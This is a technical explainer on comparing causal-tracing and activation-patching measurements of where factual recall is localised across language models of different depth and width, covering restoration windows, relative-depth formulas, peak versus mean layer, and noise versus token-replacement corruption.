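# Measuring localisation comparably across language models of different depth and width

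## What is compared when localisation is measured in models of different sizes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Seattle". Localisation is the attempt to find which parts of the network produce such an answer. Researchers who study factual recall usually do this by damaging or repairing one part of the network while it runs and measuring how much the probability of the right answer changes.

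Much of the later work builds on the method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and found that a stretch of middle layers had a large effect on the answer. Testing whether facts are more or less localised in bigger models requires comparing measurements between networks with different numbers of layers, heads and neurons. "More localised" can also mean several things, and a model may be more localised in one sense but not in another.

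### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads the current lists and adds a number to each entry. The running total for one token is that token's residual stream. The model's depth is the number of layers, and its width is the length of each token's list.

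A layer makes two kinds of addition. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, which is how the word "Seattle" at the end of a sentence can depend on "Space Needle" near the start. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time: it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the model's width. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. If h(l) is the residual stream at some token after layer l, then

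h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is what the attention heads add and m(l) is what the MLP adds.

Alpaca-7B, for example, the model in Wang and Veitch (2025), *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. Each head produces 128 numbers, so the 32 heads in a layer produce 4,096, which is the model's width.

Depth and width do not increase evenly as models get larger. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, four times as many as GPT-2 XL, but only 28 layers to GPT-2 XL's 48. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. Layer 15 is about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL but past the middle of GPT-J, so layer numbers and layer counts are not directly comparable between models.

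### Causal tracing on one prompt

Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the model three times. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves every internal state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the "Space Needle" tokens, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The main alternative to adding noise is swapping in a different subject. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the same corrupted subject but overwrites the state at one chosen token and layer with its saved clean value, then lets the later layers run normally.

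Write P for the probability of the correct answer in each run. The total effect (TE) is the damage that the corruption did, and the indirect effect (IE) is the part of the damage that one restored state repaired:

TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

normalised IE = IE / TE

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a clean probability of 0.923 and a corrupted probability of 0.001 on a nearly identical Space Needle prompt, for a total effect of 0.922. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.462, that state's indirect effect would be 0.461 and its normalised indirect effect would be 0.5, meaning that restoring it recovered half of the probability lost to corruption.

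Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a grid of indirect effects, and averaging a cell over many facts gives its average indirect effect. In GPT-2 XL, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and Meng and colleagues put the average total effect at 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. These are expected because the model computes its answer from the final state at that token, so restoring that state restores the whole prediction by construction.

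Three details of this procedure matter once there is more than one model.

Restoring a single MLP output has almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten adjacent layers at once when they traced MLPs and attention separately. Such a run of layers is called a restoration window. Any "effect of layer 17" measured this way is the combined effect of layer 17 and its neighbours.

Indirect effects can be normalised by total effects before or after averaging across facts. In an invented example, one fact has a total effect of 0.8 and an indirect effect of 0.4, and another has 0.1 for both. Averaging the two facts' ratios gives 0.75, while dividing the mean indirect effect by the mean total effect gives 0.56. A comparison between models has to use the same method throughout.

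Finally, the score can be based on logits, the raw scores a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Two models with identical components but different starting confidence would therefore show different indirect effects when measured in probabilities. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. However, a patch that merely breaks the model can also increase this difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which can be mistaken for restoring the model's performance.

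### Restoring a part and removing it

Causal tracing starts from a corrupted run and restores one component's output to its value from a clean run, to test whether that component is sufficient to bring the answer back. The opposite experiment tests whether a component is necessary to keep the answer. It starts from a clean run and either sets the component's output to zero or overwrites it with its value from a corrupted run.

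Repairing a component in a corrupted run and removing it from a clean run can give different results, as a small example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose a component C gives the right answer only when A and B both send it the right signal. Both signals are wrong in the corrupted run, so repairing only A or only B does nothing, but removing either one from the clean run stops C from giving the right answer. If C instead needs the right signal from only one of them, repairing either A or B fully restores the answer, and removing just one changes nothing.

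If the example has five components and C needs all of them, the recovery count (the smallest number of components whose repair restores the answer) is five and the damage count (the smallest number whose removal destroys it) is one. If any one of the five is enough for C, the recovery count is one and the damage count is five. So if larger models had more spare copies, an experimenter who repairs components would still find that one is enough, while an experimenter who removes them would find the fact more widely spread as models grew, and both would be correct.

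Researchers have found spare copies of roughly this kind, called backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute little until someone disables the head that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup heads compensate for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so the experimenter sees only the remaining 0.3. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) has a theorem for an idealised model in which repair and removal depend on different quantities, neither of which bounds the other without further assumptions.

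Removing and restoring activations can still give similar results in practice. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran both experiments on LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. They zeroed the MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers at a time and compared the damage at each position with the effect of restoring the same ten outputs. The rank correlation between the two was 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. This agreement is good evidence for the general region, but weaker evidence about redundancy, because zeroing ten layers at once removes any spare copies in neighbouring layers along with the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends pairing restoration with removal and adding control runs that patch unrelated states.

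### Three questions inside "more localised"

Even once the intervention is chosen, a claim that one model is more localised than another may refer to where the effect peaks, how unevenly it is distributed across layers, or how much of the model is needed to recover the answer.

The invented figures below show how these differ. Each list gives the normalised effect of every layer in order, and the effects add up to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

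| | Small model, 4 layers | Large model, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each layer | 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Peak layer | 2 | 3 |
| Relative depth of the peak | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Effect of the strongest layer | 60% | 35% |
| Layers needed for 80% of the effect | 2 | 3 |
| The same as a share of all layers | 50% | 30% |

The peak comes later in the large model if one counts layers, but earlier if one uses relative depth, which is the layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers. Neither position measures concentration, since a model could have a very early peak and a very flat curve.

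The large model is less localised by the share of the effect in its top layer, which is 35% against 60% for the small model. It also needs more layers to reach 80% of the effect. But it is more localised by recovery share, which divides that number of layers by the number available, because it needs only 30% of its layers and the small model needs 50%. The same table could therefore be used to report that scale concentrates facts or that it does the reverse. Entropy and the Gini coefficient, the standard summaries of unevenness, also rank the two models in opposite orders.

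The recovery count also depends on the threshold. The counts for the two models are one and two layers at 60% of the effect, but three and six at 90%. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a trade-off curve between the size of a set of components and the performance it recovers, and a single recovery count is one point on that curve. They consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%.

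In real models, normalised effects may not sum to 1. Two redundant components can each have a normalised effect of 1, for a total of 2. The effects of neighbouring layers also partly overlap, because restoring the residual stream at one layer restores everything that earlier layers wrote into it during the clean run.

### An effect on the answer is not proof of storage

All of these measures record how the answer changes when someone intervenes. Concluding that the fact is stored where the effect is large requires a further inference. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the places patching identifies as those where information becomes causally effective while the model runs. The model may be routing or gathering information there that other weights supplied.

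Meng and colleagues hypothesised that tracing finds where a fact is stored, and they tested this by editing. Their method, ROME, changes the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well in the layers that tracing had identified. But if tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, edits to that fact should work better in the layers where its own trace is strong.

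Hase and colleagues tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts. For each fact and layer, they computed a normalised tracing effect with a restoration window of five MLP layers and kept the largest value across tokens. They then used ROME to write a false answer into the model at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

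The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the edits, the edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most edits succeeded whatever the trace looked like, and tracing may have had little left to explain. Much of that 94.7% may be the gap between the last layer and the others. But the result also holds where success varies more. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. They also tested four editing methods on five editing problems, including erasing a fact and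 strengthening it. On the original measure of success, tracing added at most 3.2 points. This was in the problem most like tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer even though noise had been added to the subject.

Picking facts that looked well localised did not help either. In 74 of the 652 cases, at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak's effect. In these cases, tracing added 0.2 points for ROME. Repeating the study with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and with zeroing instead of restoration led to the same conclusion. The evidence covers only models of up to 6 billion parameters and short English prompts.

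Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, which would let an edit at one layer override what the model has built up at others. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well, so the two groups disagree less than it may seem. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a running model carries factual information, but they treat the best place to intervene as a separate question.

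Averaging over facts can hide a mismatch between the layers where tracing effects are strong and the layers that are good to edit. Park and Jo compared whole curves for these two measures across layers, averaged over facts. In LLaDA, the layers with stronger tracing effects were also better to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the curves diverged after the early-to-middle layers. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

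Successful editing is weak evidence of location. Wang and Veitch, who studied truthfulness rather than single facts, optimised edits to 16 attention heads that a standard method had selected in Alpaca-7B. The edits did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but so did optimised edits to 16 randomly chosen heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, five were each enough on their own. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about removal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If behaviour changes when a circuit is disabled, that shows disabling it has an effect, but does not yet single out the circuit as the behaviour's location.

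*Moir* (2026), which presents a method for editing knowledge, still treats tracing results as a sign of "highly localized factual storage". In each model, it selects the six adjacent layers with the largest summed indirect effect. A sharp peak shows that restoring those layers repairs the answer on the prompts tested. The peak alone does not establish whether the fact is stored there, or whether a larger model with a sharper peak stores its facts in fewer places.

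## Where the effect peaks: causal traces from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX-20B

The layer with the largest effect is the easiest result to read off a causal trace. If every model recalled facts in the same part of the network, that layer would stay in roughly the same place as models grew. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 XL traces on two smaller and two larger models. They found a similar pattern in all five, but the peak layer moved. How far it moved depends on how one describes a layer's position and how many layers the experimenter restores at once.

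### Five models and one set of prompts

The five models are GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters, 24 layers), GPT-2 Large (774 million, 36 layers), GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The last two come from the research group EleutherAI.

Meng and colleagues chose the 1,000 facts by having GPT-2 XL continue prompts from CounterFact and keeping those where the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. They reused these prompts for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, dropping any where the larger model predicted a different word, and adjusted the noise to the size of each EleutherAI model's embeddings. The comparison therefore excludes facts that GPT-NeoX-20B could complete correctly but GPT-2 XL could not.

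Across all these sizes, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject had a large effect. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, as in GPT-2 XL, attention mattered most at the last token of the prompt.

The layers with the strongest effects differed from model to model. In GPT-NeoX, the attention layers with strong effects came earlier in the stack, and restoring clean states before the last subject token made the right answer even less likely. Attention in the first layers at the last subject token was also more prominent in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2.

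Meng and colleagues suggest that the EleutherAI models have too few layers to spread out the reading of the subject's name, so they do it in a layer or two. That is plausible for GPT-J, but GPT-NeoX has nearly as many layers as GPT-2 XL. If the explanation were right, GPT-2 Medium should show the effect most clearly, since it is the shallowest of the five. Yet when Meng and colleagues compare it with GPT-NeoX, they describe early attention as something that appears in very large models. The EleutherAI models also run attention and the MLP in parallel within a layer, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence. Because the two models differ from GPT-2 in size, depth, training data and architecture, it is hard to say which difference moved the effect.

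The appendix shows the traces as heatmaps and curves and does not list a peak layer for the four additional models. The layers people choose to edit are not a good substitute, because Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects are a poor guide to where editing works. For example, the LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* notes that MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits GPT-J at layers 3 to 8. That looks earlier than GPT-2 XL's peak at layer 15, but the comparison is between an editing choice and a tracing result.

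### Three peaks in GPT-2 XL

Restoring GPT-2 XL's layer-15 state recovered 8.7 points on average, but a number in the appendix does not match this. Meng and colleagues write there that restoring the state around layer 15 raised the probability to 15.0% on average. The corrupted probability was 8.47%, so the gain was 6.5 points. A gain of 8.7 points would have given about 17.2%.

They report the same 15.0% for a different experiment, in which they restored ten MLP outputs centred on layer 17. The figure fits that experiment, since the main text gives its peak effect as 6.6 points. Perhaps the MLP result was printed in both places by mistake, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The discrepancy is large enough to matter when comparing models, because 8.7 points is 47% of the total effect and 6.5 points is 35%.

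In GPT-2 XL, the effect also peaks at a different layer for each kind of component: layer 15 for single states, layer 17 for windows of MLP outputs, and layer 32 for windows of attention outputs. The attention peak is at the last token of the prompt, where restoration brought the probability to 16.5%. Comparisons of peaks across models therefore have to use the same component at the same token.

The curve for restoring single states could peak even if no layer were special. Suppose the subject has several tokens, all of them noisy, and the experimenter restores only the last one. If it is restored at an early layer, attention heads in later layers can still bring in noise from the other subject tokens. Heads at the end of the prompt may already have used the noisy version by the late layers, so restoration works best somewhere in between.

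When a subject is a single token, no other token is corrupted with noise, so restoring that token's state in an early layer should undo almost all of the corruption. The mix of long and short names in the dataset can therefore shift the layer at which the average effect peaks. GPT-NeoX also tokenises text differently from GPT-2, so the same name may have a different number of tokens in the two models.

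To find out what the MLPs contribute, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So a clean state low in the model helps because later MLPs process it. Higher up, the state already contains most of what those MLPs add. When they froze attention instead, they saw no such transition.

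### Relative depth

Relative depth puts the layers of different models on one scale, but researchers calculate it in several ways. Here, L is the number of layers and l is the layer's number, counting from 0 as Meng and colleagues do. The table compares layer 15 of a 48-layer model with layer 4 of a 12-layer model.

| Formula | Layer 15 of 48 | Layer 4 of 12 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| l / L | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.021 |
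| (l + 1) / L | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| l / (L − 1) | 0.319 | 0.364 | 0.044 |

The first formula gives the point where the layer starts, and the second gives the point where it ends. The third stretches the scale so that the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. All three place the shallow model's layer later, but the gap is four times as large under the second formula as under the first.

The formulas disagree because each layer covers a range of relative depths. One layer is 2% of a 48-layer model and 8% of a 12-layer model. Layer 4 of 12 covers the range from 0.333 to 0.417, which contains layers 16 to 19 of the 48-layer model. Layer 15 falls within the range that layer 3 covers. So if the two models peaked at layers 15 and 4, the experimenter could not tell whether the difference was a real shift or a result of the smaller model's coarser layers. A reported shift of 5 percentage points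 is less than one layer of a 12-layer model, so it means little if one of the models is that shallow.

Published work uses several conventions for measuring depth. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), which compares the internal states of five models, treats the embedding layer as 0%. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) puts 1 at the last transformer block and cautions that values there need not match those from another common "last" state, because a normalisation step separates the two. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, counts how many layers a state has passed through, so "layer 15" of 32 is the fifteenth layer, 47% of the way up, whereas layer 15 in GPT-2 XL is the sixteenth.

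### The peak layer and the mean layer

The peak uses one point on the curve and ignores the rest. An alternative is the effect-weighted mean layer, which averages the layer numbers and gives each layer a weight equal to its effect:

mean layer = Σ l × IE(l) / Σ IE(l)

In the invented example from the previous section, where layer numbers start at 1, the small model's peak is layer 2 of 4 and its mean is 2.3. The large model's peak is layer 3 of 10 and its mean is 4.2. As a fraction of depth, the large model's effect is earlier by 20 percentage points for the peak and 15 for the mean.

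The two can also disagree badly. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the layer at which a 12-layer model first predicts each of 204,800 tokens correctly. The predictions come from a tuned lens, a small trained map that turns the state after any layer into a guess at the next token. Excluding the embedding, the largest share of tokens, 6.2%, is first predicted correctly at layer 0. The share then falls to between 1% and 2% for four layers and rises to 5.9%, 6.0% and 5.9% at layers 7, 8 and 9.

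The peak is therefore layer 0, while the weighted mean is about layer 6.1. If layer 0's share were 0.3 points lower, the peak would jump to layer 8 and the mean would hardly change. However, the mean falls between the two humps, at a layer where only 3.4% of tokens are first predicted correctly. These figures describe predictions on general text, not causal effects on facts, but a causal trace with two humps would have the same problems.

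GPT-2 traces have something like a first hump. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL but excluded them on the grounds that GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task. Including those layers would lower the mean. Excluding them is reasonable, but three layers are 6% of GPT-2 XL and 12.5% of GPT-2 Medium, so a comparison should report the result with and without them.

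Negative effects are a bigger problem for the mean. If layer 10 has an effect of 0.5 and layer 20 has an effect of −0.4, the formula gives a mean layer of −30. An experimenter can avoid this by counting only positive effects or by using absolute values, but these measure different things, and the choice has to be the same for every model.

Either measure needs an error bar on the layer position. Meng and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals around the effect at each layer, which clearly separate the peaks in GPT-2 XL from the low parts of the curve but don't establish how certain it is that a peak falls at layer 15 rather than 14 or 16. One way to estimate that uncertainty is to resample the facts many times, with replacement, and measure how far the peak or mean layer moves.

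### Restoring ten layers at once

The ten-layer restoration window also blurs the MLP and attention peaks. For layer l, Meng and colleagues restored layers l − 4 to l + 5, cutting the window short at either end of the model.

Suppose that one MLP layer produced the whole effect. Every ten-layer window that included that layer would restore the answer, so the trace would show a flat top ten layers wide. That flat top would cover 21% of the depth of a 48-layer model but 42% of a 24-layer model. The 24-layer model would look less localised, even though a single layer was responsible in both.

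Meng and colleagues give the ten-layer window for GPT-2 XL and do not state another for the other models. Later software treats the window as a plain number of layers. Stanford NLP's *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a tutorial that reproduces the method on GPT-2 XL, uses ten. So does the example code for a tracing library that Ecosyste.ms lists, and that example runs on GPT-2 Medium, which has half as many layers. This is what a fixed window would mean for the five models:

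| Model | Layers | Share that ten layers cover | Window closest to 21% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 42% | 5 layers |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 28% | 7 or 8 layers |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21% | 10 layers |
| GPT-J | 28 | 36% | 6 layers |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 23% | 9 layers |

Cutting windows short at the edges adds to the problem. In GPT-2 XL, 39 of the 48 positions get a full ten-layer window, but only 15 do in a 24-layer model, and only three would in a 12-layer model.

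Scaling the window with depth, as in the last column, blurs each trace by the same fraction of the model's depth. Hase and colleagues' window of five layers in GPT-J was close to this. But scaling can also bias the comparison. If recalling a fact takes about six MLP layers in any model, a window of ten covers all of them in GPT-2 XL, while a window of five misses some in GPT-2 Medium. Nobody knows in advance whether recall takes a fixed number of layers or a fixed fraction of them, so it makes sense to run both fixed and scaled windows.

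Dividing the window's effect by ten does not give the effect of each layer either. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL. They restored each MLP layer on its own and added up the effects of adjacent layers. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for example, they summed the effects of layers 2 to 6. Then they restored the same layers together. The two results would be equal if the layers acted independently.

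Joint restoration gave a higher peak than summation each time. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for a window of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. In most of the other combinations of window, score and corruption tested, the joint peak was at least 20% higher. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

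Zhang and Nanda offer two possible reasons. First, when only layer 15 is restored, layer 16 still receives a partly noisy residual stream and adds its own wrong output, which restoring both layers prevents. Second, the layers may jointly perform a computation that none of them can perform alone. Redundancy would lower the ratio, because two layers that can each restore the answer count twice in the sum but only once in the joint run. A ratio above 1 therefore suggests that these layers depend on each other more than they duplicate each other, at least under this kind of corruption.

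A rough calculation suggests that a single layer may have little effect. If the ratio of 1.59 held for Meng and colleagues' facts, the single-layer effects behind their 6.6-point MLP peak would add up to about 4.2 points, or 0.4 points per layer, compared with a total effect of 18.6 points. The trace is good evidence that a stretch of middle MLP layers matters, but it gives little support to the idea that one of them holds the fact.

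The ratios come from GPT-2 XL. If layers reinforce each other more in deep models than in shallow ones, using a window would inflate the peak more in deep models, making them appear more localised. Repeating the test on GPT-2 Medium and Large would show whether this happens. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

### Whether equal relative depth means equal function

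If all these measurements agree and two models both peak a third of the way up, the natural reading is that both recall facts at the same stage of processing. This assumes that layers at the same relative depth do similar work.

Some evidence supports this. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fed 2,048 web texts into each model and, for each text at every layer, recorded its neighbours, the ten other texts that produced the most similar internal states. They treated two layers as alike if they gave the same neighbours. The neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model, and matched best between models at proportionally similar depths. This pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

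The match is approximate, and Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture. In their opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours for one text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so those layers are 31% and 48% of the way up. Scaling by depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. This one example does not prove that layer 13 would have matched less well, but it does show that layers can match closely at very different relative depths.

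Agreement at equal relative depth is also weaker in the middle of the network, the part that matters most here. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* reports a mean agreement between pairs of models of about 0.65 at the final layer and between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle, on a scale where chance gives 0. Agreement is lowest at 25% depth, close to GPT-2 XL's factual peak at about 31%. The models may be doing different things at that depth, or doing the same things a few layers apart.

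Work on when an answer first appears is more directly relevant to facts. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions and recorded the state at the last token of the prompt after each layer. For each answer, such as "Argentina", he averaged the states of all training questions to which the model gave that answer. He then checked how often the state for a new question was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In every model, this share jumped at a single layer, rising from 32% to 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

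| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size, but their jumps are 24 percentage points of relative depth apart. Qwen2.5-7B has fewer layers, yet its jump comes later both in relative depth and by layer number.

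Rana also ran a causal test on questions that a model had answered wrongly, shifting the state at one layer from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. At every depth he tried before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% of depth, it corrected 83% to 97%, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. So at 60% of depth, such a shift can already work in Llama-3.1-8B but not yet in Qwen2.5-7B, and an experimenter who intervened there in both models would be comparing different stages.

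This evidence concerns the last token of the prompt, where the answer arrives. The MLP peak in causal tracing is at the last token of the subject, and models could match on that peak but still differ in when they move the result to the last token of the prompt. Rana also tested only four models, though differences this large are hard to explain by rounding.

Comparing models with the same number of layers avoids the rounding problem. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a tuned lens to find the first layer at which the right answer to a factual prompt appears. Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers. When the answer was a single token, it first appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama.

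That gap does not appear for every kind of token. Words such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 in both models, and the first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25 in both. No single rescaling of one model's depth could line up all three results. Part of the gap may come from the facts tested, since Gupta and colleagues used only prompts that each model answered correctly, which left 1,397 single-token facts for Pythia and 1,868 for Llama.

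The length of the answer matters even within one model. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token appeared at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. After "New York", for example, "City" is much easier to predict. But the number of tokens in an answer depends on the model's vocabulary, so two models can differ on the same fact simply because they tokenise the answer differently.

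The method matters about as much as the model. Rana's jump in Llama-3.1-8B comes at layer 15, while Gupta and colleagues' single-token answers in Llama3-8B appear at layer 20. The two models are closely related and equally deep, although their versions and the questions differ. The five-layer difference is as large as the one between Pythia and Llama under a single method.

A tuned lens shows what information a trained map can extract from a state, but the model may not use that information. Gupta and colleagues partly checked this by moving states between a sentiment task and a multiple-choice task. The layers at which the transferred state began to control the type of answer agreed well with the lens results. They did not run this check on factual recall.

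Relative depth may work better among models of the same family. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 models from six families. They disabled attention heads one at a time, measured how much this changed text the model had memorised word for word, and averaged the results for each layer. After they adjusted for the number of layers, the layer-by-layer curves for Pythia models of different sizes had an average similarity close to 0.9. Curves from different families were less alike, although the three generations of OLMo resembled one another.

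Two curves can be very similar overall but peak at different layers, or peak at similar layers but differ elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also looked at the heads that matter across many types of text in Pythia-12B and OLMo2-13B. In both models, these heads were most common in the early-middle layers. After that, their number fell steadily in Pythia, while OLMo2 had another group in the middle-to-late layers. Comparing the mean layers of these heads would show this difference between the models, which comparing only the peaks would miss.

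These results concern attention heads and memorised passages, so they carry over to MLPs and facts only by analogy. Rana's two Llama models, at 47% and 62%, also show that even related models can differ. Still, the results are a reason to consider Meng and colleagues' traces in two groups. GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL allow a cleaner comparison of size, because including GPT-J and GPT-NeoX changes the model family as well as the scale.

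## Noise and word replacement as ways of corrupting a fact

Meng and colleagues started every trace, from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX, by adding noise to the subject. If the noise damaged one model more than another, or in a different way, the peaks could differ even if both models recalled facts identically.

### Two ways to hide the subject

Gaussian noising keeps the words of the prompt and changes the numbers that stand for them. If e is the embedding of a subject token, the model instead receives

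e′ = e + ε

where each entry of ε is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Meng and colleagues gave that curve a standard deviation of 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's own token embeddings, and they ran each prompt with ten different draws. The method works on any subject and needs no second prompt.

Token replacement swaps the subject for a similar one. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and the right answer changes from Paris to Kyoto. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, because the experimenter copies a state from one position in the clean run to the same position in the corrupted run.

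The choice of corruption also determines which components a trace can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Components that detect a political leader, or that make the answer a country, behave the same way in both prompts, so restoring them changes nothing. Adding noise to Merkel's name may remove that general information too. Restoring a component that encodes only "this is a politician" could then raise the probability of "Germany" under noise but not under replacement.

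### The same facts under both corruptions

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' datasets. GPT-2 XL scored 49.0% on these prompts, a figure they call accuracy in the main text and the mean probability of the correct token in an appendix. They corrupted the subject with each method, restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token, and compared the resulting curves.

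The effect had a clear peak near layer 16 under noise, but that peak hardly stood out under word replacement, whether the answer was scored by probability or by logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. In GPT-2 Large, the effect was also more concentrated under noise, with windows of three and five layers. The single-layer peak in GPT-2 XL was already weak under noise, and was weak or absent under replacement.

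This is a large difference, given that the model and the facts are the same. If one researcher traced a small model with word replacement and another traced a large model with noise, a peak twice as high in the large model would not be evidence that the models differ.

Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak under noise is an illusion. Replacement may also lower the peak by introducing a competing answer. When the corrupted prompt contains "Kinkakuji Temple", the layers outside the restoration window still process that name and push the model towards "Kyoto", which the five restored MLP outputs have to outweigh. Noise usually introduces no competing answer, so restoring the same five outputs may have a larger effect.

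### What noise does inside the model

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off distribution, giving its layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, on a task for which earlier researchers had worked out what individual attention heads do. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should predict "Mary". At the last token, a few heads called name movers attend to a name and copy it to the output. On 500 uncorrupted prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention.

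Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John". When they replaced it with "Mary", the name movers attended to "John" instead, which is correct when Mary gives the book. When they added noise, the name movers split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

They then restored the heads that largely control the name movers. This brought the logit difference back to 1.04 under word replacement but only 0.49 under noise, on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

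Noise lowered the probability of the right name from 0.48 to 0.13, while word replacement lowered it to 0.03. The run with noise was harder to repair even though noise had damaged the answer less, which fits the suspicion that noise had disrupted more than the information about who gave the book.

Zhang and Nanda also found that a first-layer head that normally helps with the task appeared to hurt performance under noise. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, perhaps because first-layer heads receive the noisy embeddings directly. They call all this evidence tentative, and it comes from a task about names in a sentence rather than recalled facts.

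The choice of tokens to corrupt also mattered. Activation patching missed at least two of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John" or replaced it. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, it found all three in five of the six combinations of corruption method and score.

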